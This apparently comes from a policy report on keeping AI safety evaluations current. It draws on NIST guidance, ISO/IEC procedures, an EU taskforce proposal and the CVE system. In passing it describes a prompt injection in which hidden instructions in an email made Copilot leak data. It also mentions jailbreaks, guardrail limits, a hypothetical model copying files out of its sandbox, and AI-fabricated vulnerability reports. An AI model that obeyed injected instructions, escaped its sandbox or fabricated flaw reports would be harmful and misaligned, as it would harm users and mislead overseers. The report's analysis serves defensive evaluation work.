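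An AI evaluator could treat an outdated test similarly, keeping it available to interpret old results but no longer accepting it as evidence that a new model is safe. NIST's long notice periods are less suitable for AI tests. The eight years allowed for SHA-1 give organizations time to replace equipment and software, but AI tests can saturate within one to four years, so an evaluator who gave eight years' notice would probably have to withdraw the test much earlier.

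### Drafting guidance on AI evaluation

The part of NIST that works most directly on AI evaluation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until at least the summer of 2026, it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The name probably changed because of a September 2026 executive order, which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The center's duties include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

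NIST is also using new document numbers. The 2025 edition of its guide to attacks on AI systems was NIST AI 100-2e2025, while the draft that NIST (2026) released on 9 November is SP 2400-102e2026. The year in each number identifies the edition, but anyone searching for the old series could miss the newest one. An evaluation report that relies on such a guide should therefore give the guide's full title, date and number.

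CAISI published a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. AI 800-3, the report on statistical models, covers the analysis in more detail. AI 800-2 is voluntary, and CAISI expected to publish guidance on other kinds of evaluation later.

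The public had 60 days to comment, until 31 March. CAISI asked which practices were established, which were emerging, and when other kinds of evaluation would be more useful. The draft focuses on what models can do, and researchers from Princeton University argued that evaluators should also measure reliability, because accuracy alone isn't enough.

By early December 2026, more than eight months after comments closed, NIST's list of AI news did not include a final version of AI 800-2. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, had already referred readers of its July guidance to the draft for more advice on testing AI agents. If the final version differs from the draft, readers won't be able to tell which practices an evaluator used from the statement "we followed AI 800-2" alone.

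This pace is slow compared with AI progress. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown more than fourfold between the January draft and early December. But AI 800-2 is guidance on method, which goes out of date much more slowly than a list of recommended benchmarks would.

Two further drafts show that much of this guidance is still at an early stage. In August 2026 NIST published AI 200-2, which proposes a framework for assessing the real-world effects of many kinds of AI system. On 24 November it released SP 2400-801, a draft on evaluating uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using an AI model. Researchers often measure uplift by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model. NIST is accepting comments on this draft for 90 days, until 22 February 2027.

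Settling the method early is especially worthwhile for uplift studies, because repeating one is expensive. If participants got the wrong amount of training or too little time, rescoring their stored answers can't fix the result, and the evaluator has to recruit new participants. By then, the model tested in the first study may no longer be the newest.

CAISSI can test new models as they come out, without waiting for final guidance, which goes through a slower cycle of drafts and comments. Under its earlier name, it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, had released on 16 June. The center also works with companies on new tests. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks that came out of a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI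 benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### A test program with hidden data

Another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026 and will add tests as the program grows. Outside organizations can supply a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers can submit models, which NIST runs on the hidden data in a closed environment. NIST scores every model on a task in the same way.

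NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the first three tests as image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of them measures whether the model itself is safe, and "public safety" refers only to the subject of the images. The program is still a useful example of how a public agency can run tests without revealing their items.

The road map that NIST (2026) published on 24 July has four phases:

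- In phase 1, NIST accepts a very limited number of new tests and models while it works out how to collaborate with outsiders.
- Phase 2 adds a small number, chosen to widen the range of tasks and evaluation techniques.
- Phase 3 adds a large number of both.
- Phase 4 continues this growth and adapts the program to new needs.

The road map doesn't give dates for the phases because their timing depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organizations take part. NIST hopes to eventually have hundreds of tests. It launched the program with results from only one model, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into early results from so few tasks.

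Hiding the data prevents accidental contamination, provided the dataset was never public and NIST keeps it secure. But it doesn't stop saturation, and it makes errors harder to find. Outsiders found many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam by reading its questions, which they couldn't do with an AITE dataset. NIST and the organization that supplied the data would have to find such errors themselves.

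The road map explains how tests join the program but has no rule for correcting or retiring them. NIST will update the program's leaderboard periodically, and each added test could shift a model's average even if the model hasn't changed. NIST plans to avoid much of this problem by showing the dataset, task, metric and uncertainty for each result, so readers can compare two models on the same test. Anyone who combines those results into a single ranking would first need to settle on a fixed set of tests.

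### What the 2026 proof says about updates

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI security. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, concerns guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop a model from responding to unacceptable prompts. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts an argument that goes back to Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof. The paper's final version appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

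Vassilev represents a guardrail as a checker C(T, p), a program that returns 1 only if the statement T is true and p is a proof of it that the program can verify. A policy Π determines which prompts are unacceptable. There are infinitely many such prompts if their length has no limit, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding harmless text. The main theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T that it cannot verify with any proof:

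C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

The proof uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n", for some number n. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.

Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all the prompts and possible proofs until the checker returns 1, then outputs that prompt. If n is 1 million, writing n takes only 20 bits. If the rest of the code takes 10,000 bits, the whole program is 10,020 bits long. Yet it outputs a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program of 1 million bits or less can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement.

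Real models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second theorem for this case. In principle, someone could examine every prompt, but there are far too many for any organization to do so.

Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails, but the theorem doesn't prove this. The statement that the checker can't verify concerns the length of the programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without any information about those programs. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop all the harmful ones, but it would also make the model useless. A proof that no useful guardrail is perfect would have to define "useful" and show that any guardrail meeting the definition lets a harmful prompt through.

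Experiments are better evidence for the practical warning. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks against AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST recommends that red teams constantly look for new attacks, that developers update their guardrails against those attacks, and that organizations prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

Neither the proof nor the announcement determines how often to update. NIST calls the effort "continuous" but doesn't specify an interval in days or months. The theorem includes no measure of time, such as how quickly attackers find new prompts or how long an updated guardrail resists them. Vassilev argues only that an update can help because prompts that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. To set an update schedule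 based on that aim, a developer would need to estimate the resources needed to find an attack, how quickly attackers share it and how long a fix takes to deploy.

The proof is also about guardrails, not the tests for assessing them. A fixed set of jailbreak prompts is still useful for checking that a new version of a model resists old attacks. But a perfect score doesn't show that the model resists attacks outside the set, and adding new prompts every month instead of every year wouldn't change that. To find out how the model handles unfamiliar attacks, the evaluator also needs people or AI systems to search for them during the evaluation.

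## How do ISO standards change, and how do laws refer to them?

NIST decides on its own when to change its guidance, but an international standard changes only when enough countries vote for the change. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish AI standards jointly, work through committees of national standards bodies. Laws, contracts and certificates cite these standards, so a new edition can change what a company has to do.

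### From proposal to publication

The procedures for ISO standards are in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives. The latest edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) is the first to give both organizations a single set of rules, which took effect on 5 October 2026. A new standard normally goes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks |
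| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Not fixed |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final draft | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO or IEC corrects remaining errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

With an eight-week committee stage, these periods add up to 44 weeks. Committees and the central offices may take up to another 44 weeks to prepare and send out texts between stages. Writing the first draft and settling disagreements take more time still.

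The committee's chair can cut the first vote to eight weeks and skip the committee stage. If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. With all these shortcuts, the fixed periods total 26 weeks.

To pass the enquiry and approval votes, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. If 30 participating members vote and eight oppose the draft, it fails even though 73% support it. Abstentions don't count, and a country's negative vote counts only if it includes technical comments explaining what is wrong with the draft. Nobody can make technical changes after the final vote, and any comments wait until the next review.

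ISO/IEC cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although a standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. If cyber capability kept growing at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 200-fold in 36 months. It would more than double even in the 26 weeks that the quickest route takes. A committee that wrote a cyber test through this process could easily publish one that the newest models had already saturated.

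### Reviews and smaller changes

ISO has traditionally reviewed its standards every five years. Committees will instead use stability dates from 1 May 2027, according to a circular from ISO (2026). A stability date is the year through which a committee expects a document to remain unchanged. For a first edition, it can be at most five years away.

Before a document's stability date, the committee decides whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. The committee can confirm a document any number of times, and each time can set a new stability date up to 12 years away. Twelve years would be far too long for an AI test, but the committee can choose an earlier date and can start a revision at any time.

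A revision skips the proposal vote but otherwise goes through the usual stages. Committees also have several ways to make smaller changes or publish sooner.

| Instrument | Purpose | How it passes | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Changes part of a standard | Same stages as a revision | A third amendment requires a new edition |
| Correction | Fixes an error or ambiguity that could lead to incorrect or unsafe use | No vote by national bodies | Can't update outdated content |
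| Clarification | Explains existing text in urgent cases | A working group agrees on an answer, due within four weeks of accepting the request | Can't change any requirement |
| Technical specification | Covers a subject that is still developing | Eight-week ballot, two-thirds majority | First stability date at most five years away |
| Publicly available specification | Meets an urgent need | Eight-week ballot, simple majority | Withdrawn after six years unless converted |

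ISO and IEC's rule for corrections is stricter than NIST's practice with patch releases, one of which added a new control. ISO and IEC would need an amendment or a revision to do that. Users can therefore adopt an ISO correction without checking whether it gives them new duties. But correcting an error in a test method can still change the results, as correcting a benchmark's answer key can.

A committee can publish a standard as a database if its content changes often. Someone files a request to add or change an entry, and a content manager checks it, normally within four weeks. Experts then comment, by default for eight weeks, and the manager has up to four weeks to revise the proposal. National bodies vote for six weeks. The manager then has up to four weeks to report the result and two to send the approved entries for publication. That makes 28 weeks, which is no faster than the quickest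 route for a new standard. The advantage is that the rest of the database stays closed to debate, and the manager can split a request so that a disputed entry doesn't delay the others.

### Dated and undated references

A law or contract can cite a standard with or without a date. A dated citation, such as "ISO/IEC 27001:2013", refers only to the 2013 edition, while an undated one, such as "ISO/IEC 27001", refers to the latest edition, including any amendments.

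US federal regulations use dated references, so when an agency incorporates a standard into a regulation, later editions don't apply until the agency changes the regulation. The American National Standards Institute's list, *ISO IBR Standards*, includes both the 2005 and 2017 editions of ISO/IEC 17025, which covers the competence of testing laboratories, and has a separate entry for the 2006 correction to the older edition. An edition can therefore keep its legal force long after a newer one is published, and a laboratory has to check which one applies to its work.

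The move to the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard for managing information security, shows how each kind of reference affects a certified firm. ISO and IEC published the edition in October 2022, nine years after the previous one. It reorganized the security controls and reduced their number from 114 to 93, mainly by merging them. The 93 include 11 new controls, such as those for cloud services and for gathering information about threats.

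Independent certifiers, not ISO, certify firms. The International Accreditation Forum, an association of the bodies that supervise these certifiers, set the timetable. Certifiers could issue new certificates for the 2013 edition until the end of April 2024, and all remaining certificates for that edition ended by 31 October 2025. A firm that wanted to stay certified had three years to compare its controls with the new list, fill the gaps and pass an audit.

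Suppose a certified firm had a customer in 2022 whose contract required certification to "ISO/IEC 27001:2013". The firm could meet this requirement without changing anything until October 2025, when certification to the 2013 edition ended. It then had to renegotiate the contract, even if its security had improved.

The second contract required certification to "ISO/IEC 27001", with no date. Read literally, it put the firm in breach on the day the new edition came out, before the firm could reasonably have passed an audit. Most customers would probably have accepted the three-year transition, but the outcome of a dispute could depend on whether the contract mentioned it. The undated reference also included a February 2024 amendment, which requires organizations to consider whether climate change is relevant to their management system. A reference to the 2022 edition includes that amendment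 only if the contract names the amendment too.

Neither contract was well drafted. A better one would specify an edition and when the next one replaces it, for example at the end of the official transition period.

The same choice matters more in a law on AI evaluation. With a dated reference, developers know which test they have to pass, but the law may still require that test after every new model passes it. An undated reference keeps the test current but lets a standards committee change legal duties without a vote in parliament. An unchanged model could also suddenly fail to meet a threshold because the new test is harder. A law could instead name the edition and let a regulator approve its successor, with a short period in which both are valid. During that period, evaluators could run both versions on the same models and link the scores. Three years would be too long, since the old test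 could saturate before the transition ended.

### Where AI standards stand

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organization assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and improves its processes. A certificate shows that an auditor found such a system in place, not that any particular model passed a safety test. As a first edition, ISO/IEC 42001 should come up for review by 2028.

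Work on testing is at an earlier stage. In 2022, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification on measuring the performance of machine-learning classifiers. A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers testing AI systems more broadly. Committees have used technical specifications for parts of this work, which suits a subject that is still developing. These documents cover methods, so they don't supply dangerous-capability tasks or set the score that should trigger safeguards.

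Standards have a more direct legal role in Europe. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act that the standard covers. The citation names a particular edition, so a revision doesn't carry the same legal benefit until the Commission cites it too.

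The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to reach public enquiry, on quality management, did so only in October 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules, partly because the standards were not ready. Under the proposal, the rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

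These delays concern high-risk systems, not the dangerous-capability evaluations that the Act requires for the most capable general-purpose models. But they show the danger of making a legal duty depend on an unfinished standard. Companies can reasonably object that they don't know how to comply, and lawmakers then come under pressure to postpone the duty. For those general-purpose models, the Act lets developers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists, so the duty to evaluate can apply before the standard is finished.

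### Should tests become international standards?

The main advantage of consensus standards is legitimacy. A developer that writes its own test can make it easy to pass, and a government that writes one may favor its own companies. ISO's procedure gives many countries a vote and requires committees to respond to every comment. Consensus means that no important group still opposes the draft on a substantial issue, so it doesn't require unanimity. The committee's leaders have to try to resolve such opposition, but an opposing group can't veto the draft.

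Standards also offer legal certainty, because companies can plan around a published text and its stability date. International standards have a special status under a World Trade Organization agreement on technical barriers to trade, and ISO's members can adopt them as national standards. A developer might then be able to use one evaluation report in several countries instead of repeating similar tests for each government.

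*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an analysis led from the University of Oxford, compares risk-management standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The standards include ISO 31000, which covers risk in general, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. The analysis excludes ISO/IEC 42001 because risk is only one part of what that standard covers.

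The comparison found that safety frameworks name specific dangers and set capability thresholds, which the risk standards do not, but often don't explain why a threshold is where it is. Risk standards treat risk as a combination of a harm's severity and likelihood. A capability threshold usually describes only what the model can do, so two thresholds with the same label may represent very different risks. Under the standards, organizations should also provide enough staff and money for risk management, which most of the frameworks leave vague.

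On the other hand, some frameworks cover the reporting of serious incidents, which ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly address. Testing by outsiders is also more common in the frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the standards are rigorous but often abstract, and that committees don't update them fast enough for the most advanced AI. They recommend that future standards set clear criteria for when an organization must update its risk management. They also think the organization should check whether the system still works, in addition to making regular updates. Their evidence comes from the documents' contents, so it can't show whether following ISO 31000 helps a firm manage AI risks better in practice.

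The most obvious objection to putting test content in a standard is that the process is slow, but ISO has the publicly available specification for urgent cases. If an outside organization has already published a suitable document, a committee's chair can start an eight-week ballot on adopting it, and a simple majority is enough. The international network of AI institutes could, in principle, have its guidance on automated evaluation adopted this way within months. This option answers the objection fairly well for guidance on method, but less well for test items, because a committee would need another ballot each time the items became too easy.

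Secrecy is a harder problem, because national bodies can't vote responsibly on test items they haven't seen, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely. For tests on biological weapons or cyberattacks, leaked items could also help someone cause harm. A committee could avoid this by standardizing how evaluators write, check and store items, and leaving the items themselves to a smaller body. ISO/IEC already has a similar arrangement for documents that need frequent changes, in which a board appoints a maintenance agency and approves its rules. Such an agency could replace test items without a vote by every country, but outsiders would have to trust it to keep the test equally difficult.

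Thresholds fall somewhere in between. Countries may want a say in how much risk is acceptable, and a threshold they voted on would have more legitimacy than one a company set for itself. But they may disagree for years, and a compromise could be too vague to settle any real case. A standard could more easily require developers to justify their thresholds and publish the date and reason for each change.

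### The proposal for an EU taskforce

A regulator could also have a smaller group of experts update standards. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed this for the EU, then the only jurisdiction to require evaluations of general-purpose AI (GPAI). They argued that rigid standards could be worse than none in such a young field, because evaluators would stop trying better methods.

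The taskforce would publish updated standards regularly, for example every twelve months, or sooner after a qualified alert. It would also maintain a list of risks, approve outside evaluators and audit their work. Its standards would promote four qualities:

- Internal validity means that a result is true of the test setting and not caused by a flaw in the method, such as how a question is worded.
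- External validity means that the result also tells evaluators something about the model's behavior outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results.
- Portability means that other organizations can run the test on their own systems without much extra work.

The last two favor a pinned test, but external validity often requires changing the test as models and their uses change. An annual edition is a reasonable compromise because evaluators can reproduce results within each year. But cyber capability can grow so much in a year that the option to update early would be very important.

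Paskov and colleagues suggested two possible host bodies under the AI Act. One was the scientific panel of independent experts, whose members must be independent of AI developers. The other was the advisory forum, which can include industry and is linked to ISO through CEN, a permanent member. The panel would be better protected against developers who want easier tests, but the forum would have more direct access to people who know the newest models. To reduce this trade-off, the proposal would let industry experts advise a taskforce within the panel without joining it.

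The paper acknowledged that the taskforce might not be able to match industry salaries, and that rules on consensus and conflicts of interest could make it as slow as the bodies it was meant to outpace. It also warned that extra paperwork could discourage new evaluators, and that officials might relax because a standard existed, even if nobody knew whether it reduced risk. As alternatives or additions, the paper suggested regulating the harm that AI systems cause instead of how developers test them, and paying people who discover new risks.

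Paskov and colleagues hoped that the EU's Code of Practice would commit developers to giving the taskforce documents and access to their models. The final code, published in July 2025, set duties for developers' own safety frameworks but did not create the taskforce. Under the AI Act, the scientific panel still has part of the taskforce's proposed work, helping to develop tools and methods for evaluating general-purpose models, including benchmarks. The Act does not specify how often the panel should update these tools and methods.

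## What can be learned from the CVE list of software flaws?

International standards committees can take years to agree on a text. Computer security teams need to hear about new flaws sooner than that, so they rely on the CVE list, a public list that grows every day under rules that rarely change. An AI evaluation standard could likewise have a quick process for reporting new dangers and a slower one for changing the test.

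CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The list gives each publicly known flaw in software or hardware an identifier, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed, which let attackers read data from the memory of many web servers. According to NIST, the program began in 1999, and the MITRE Corporation, a US nonprofit, runs it with government sponsorship. With a shared identifier, the person who found a flaw, the company that fixes it and the customers who install the fix can be sure they mean the same flaw.

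### From report to record

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) determine who may issue identifiers. A numbering authority is an organization allowed to issue them within an agreed scope. Many are software companies that cover their own products. Others include research groups, national response teams and firms that pay people to find bugs.

Someone who finds a flaw first contacts the authority with the most appropriate scope, usually the company that makes the product. The authority decides whether the report describes a real flaw, and whether it describes more than one. The main test for counting flaws is whether they are "independently fixable". If they are, each should get its own identifier, but if the authority can't tell, it should issue only one. Products that share faulty code also share an identifier.

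The authority can issue the identifier before the public knows about the flaw, which gives the company time to prepare a fix. Once the authority discloses the flaw, it has 72 hours to publish a record but should aim for 24. The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, describe the flaw in English and link to a public source. It should also give the flaw's type or cause, though the authority can add this later if it doesn't yet know it.

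A company might prefer to ignore a report of an embarrassing flaw. If the flaw is already public and the company declines to issue an identifier or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization called a Root decides whether the flaw is real. If it is, the Root has up to 72 hours to get another authority to issue the identifier. When everyone meets these deadlines, a company can delay an identifier by about six days but can't block it.

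After publishing a record, the authority can still correct it, merge it with a duplicate, or reject it with an explanation if there was no flaw after all.

### Daily entries and rare rule changes

The CVE Program's rules change far less often than its list. Version 3.0 took effect in March 2020 (CVE Program, 2020). Work on version 4.0 began in mid-2022. The CVE Program (2024) explained that it wanted to be able to make small, important changes to the rules "without starting over again". The program's board approved version 4.0 in May 2024, and numbering authorities had 90 days to adjust before it took effect that August, according to a later notice (CVE Program, 2024).

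Smaller revisions followed in May 2025 and August 2026. The latest took effect five days after approval, probably because it mostly clarified existing rules. The board must still announce changes in advance and let participants comment. It also can't apply new rules to existing identifiers and records, so a change in how authorities count flaws doesn't alter old entries.

The identifier has been even more stable. It consists of the letters CVE, a year and a number, which had four digits until the program allowed longer numbers in 2014. Four digits are enough for 9,999 flaws a year. The news article *Google* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 10,740 newly disclosed flaws in August 2026 alone, so a year's supply of four-digit numbers would now run out in less than a month. Adding digits left every earlier identifier valid. When the program changes the format of the records, it must give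 numbering authorities a test system and reasonable time to try the new format.

### What happened when the severity score changed

A CVE identifier doesn't show how serious a flaw is, so security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. A scorer rates features of the flaw, such as whether the attacker needs a login, and the system converts the ratings into a score. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS.

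Version 2 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, from 2007, rated a flaw's damage to the whole computer. Version 3.0, from 2015, rated the damage to the faulty component and added a rating for whether an attack could spread beyond it. It also rated the access an attacker needs separately from any action by the victim, and introduced a "critical" category for scores of 9.0 and above. In 2019, version 3.1 clarified the definitions and corrected a rounding problem that could make two programs calculate different scores for the same flaw, but left nearly all basic scores the same.

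Version 4.0, from November 2023, rates damage to the faulty system and to other systems separately. FIRST also replaced the formula. It sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups and used experts' comparisons to decide how severe each group was.

When FIRST introduced version 3.0, it published examples that scored the same flaws under the old and new versions. Four of them show how much the change in score varied from flaw to flaw.

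| Flaw | Version 2 | Version 3.0 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 5.0 | 7.5 | A leak of critical data counts as high impact even if it is partial |
| Script injection in phpMyAdmin (CVE-2013-1937) | 4.3 | 6.1 | The damage to the victim's browser counts |
| Malicious PDF in Adobe Reader (CVE-2009-0658) | 9.3 | 7.8 | Opening a file no longer counts as a network attack |
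| Shellshock (CVE-2014-6271) | 10.0 | 9.8 | The new formula gives a slightly lower maximum for this type of flaw |

Some severity scores rose and others fell, and version 4.0 of the scoring system changed them again. Under version 4.0, with equivalent ratings, Heartbleed scores 8.7 and Shellshock 9.3. FIRST chose the examples to illustrate the system, so they don't show the average change across all flaws.

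A changed score can also change a decision. Suppose a company promises to fix, within 30 days, every flaw that scores 7.0 or more. That promise would cover Heartbleed under CVSS version 3.0 but not under version 2. A contract with a fixed threshold therefore has to specify the CVSS version.

NIST published version 2 and version 3 scores together from December 2015 until July 2022, when it stopped producing version 2 scores for new flaws but kept the old ones in its database. The six-and-a-half-year overlap gave users plenty of time to compare the two and adjust their rules. It also took fairly little extra work, because an analyst who has already studied a flaw can rate it twice. An AI evaluator who wants the same overlap may have to run every model twice.

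Two organizations can score the same flaw differently even when they use the same version of CVSS. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck* (2026) compares NIST's ratings with those of VulnCheck, a security firm that also issues CVE identifiers. They agreed on 270 of 320 individual ratings, or 84%. For one flaw, VulnCheck decided that an attacker needed no prior access, while NIST thought a local attacker would normally need some. On a flaw with high impact in every category, NIST's rating alone would lower the score from 8.4 to 7.8. An organization that compares scores from different years should therefore check who assigned them and under which version.

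### When analysis can't keep up

Many security teams get severity scores for software flaws from NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which includes every CVE record. NIST's analysts used to try to add a severity score and a list of affected products to each record, a process NIST calls enrichment. A security team can learn from an unenriched record that a flaw exists, but may have to work out for itself how urgent the flaw is and which of its systems are at risk.

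NIST has not cleared the backlog of CVE records that began to build up in early 2024. NIST (2026) reports that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean* (Jericho, 2026) reports that the CVE Program published 48,175 records that year, about 6,000 more than NIST enriched.

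On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyze every CVE record. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that federal agencies use, and flaws in software that the government has defined as critical (SecurityWeek, 2026). Other records still enter the database, but NIST doesn't schedule them for analysis. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into the same "not scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority had already provided one. Users can email NIST to request an analysis, which it will do if it has the staff.

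Google's monthly count then rose from 5,045 in January to its August peak. At its 2025 pace, NIST could have analyzed about 3,500 of the flaws disclosed in August and would have added more than 7,000 to its backlog. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE records for the year by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to people searching for flaws with AI.

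According to *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026), FIRST predicted in February that there would be about 43,757 CVE records for 2026. By the end of April, the count was 46% above the forecast's pace, almost entirely because two organizations had greatly increased their output. An agency that hired analysts based on the forecast would have had only about two-thirds of the staff it needed. Anyone planning a register of AI dangers should expect similar unexpected surges, since a single developer with a new automated testing tool could multiply the number of reports.

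Quick intake also lets in bad entries. Jericho estimates that at least 4,000 of the 2025 records don't describe distinct flaws, because a commercial database that includes every CVE record lists only 44,146 flaws for that year. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 flaws from one online code repository, and that these had still reached the NVD. Under the numbering rules, an authority that still can't decide whether a flaw is real after a good-faith effort is supposed to issue an identifier. That is sensible when reports are scarce and experts write them, but less so when a language model can produce a convincing report in seconds.

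NIST's priorities are easier to defend because attackers use few of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, which has stayed stable as the total number of flaws has grown. However, a rule that gives priority to known attacks can act too late. Greig describes a flaw that an AI agent found in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups joined within a week. Unless such a flaw also affects federal or critical software, NIST gives it priority only after attacks have begun.

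Funding has been another weak point. In April 2025 it was unclear whether the US government would keep funding the program. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) stepped in at the last minute and extended MITRE's contract by 11 months, to March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. By the time CISA stepped in, members of the CVE board had announced a nonprofit that could take over the list, Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025) reports. Much depended on that one contract. The US government has always been the program's only funder, and even the European Union's vulnerability database uses CVE identifiers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. The think tank wants other countries to share the cost. CISA opposes privatizing the program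 because a private owner would have conflicts of interest.

In September 2026, CISA proposed reforms to the CVE program's governance, participation, data systems and record content (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). In August, NIST had asked the public how to modernize the NVD for AI-powered research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Both agencies are trying to improve the quality and handling of records, because the CVE program already collects them quickly.

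### A register of AI failures

A similar list for AI could separate discovering a new danger from deciding to change a test. Someone who found a failure, such as a model copying files out of its sandbox, would report it to the developer. If the developer didn't respond within a few days, an independent body would take over. Staff would try to reproduce the failure and then publish a numbered record with the model's exact version, the harness, and how many attempts failed.

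The register would grow daily, but the test suite would stay fixed between editions, which its maintainers might publish every six months. For each edition, they might write new items for the most serious confirmed failures and list the record numbers covered. Developers could then compare scores within an edition and see which known failures it leaves out. The maintainers could add optional items immediately for an urgent danger, as NIST does with new controls in SP 800-53.

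This would work only if checking kept pace with reporting. Suppose the register receives 60 reports a month and its staff can check 40, starting with the oldest. After six months, 120 reports are waiting, and the new edition would miss everything that arrived in the last two months. The test suite would keep falling further behind the register, even though the register looked up to date. The operator therefore needs a rule from the start for which reports to check first, preferably one based on how much harm a failure could cause, without requiring evidence that someone has been hurt.

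### Where the comparison breaks down

Some AI flaws already fit the CVE list. The CVE rules forbid a numbering authority from refusing an identifier solely because the product uses AI. In 2025, for example, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. It let an attacker steal data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The flaw was in one company's product, and Microsoft could fix it on its own servers.

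Other failures have no clear boundary. The same jailbreak may work in thousands of wordings and on models from several companies. Asking whether two wordings are independently fixable doesn't help much, because more training might stop both, or stop one and make the other more effective. The rule that groups products by shared code doesn't settle the matter either, because the models may share no code. Giving each wording its own number would fill the register with duplicates, but giving all jailbreaks one number would make the record too vague to test.

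Many jailbreaks wouldn't qualify for the CVE list. Under the CVE rules, a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a flaw unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific fault. Filters for harmful prompts are usually imperfect in this sense. The CVE definition of a flaw also focuses on damage to a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a model may help someone design a weapon without any such damage.

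AI failures are also harder to declare fixed. A software record can list the versions that contain a flaw and the version that fixes it, but a model may fail only some of the time. Suppose an attacker's prompt succeeds in 5% of attempts and extra training lowers this to 0.5%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times still has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 99% before. A register would have to record the failure rate and the number of attempts, because labelling the failure "fixed" would be misleading.

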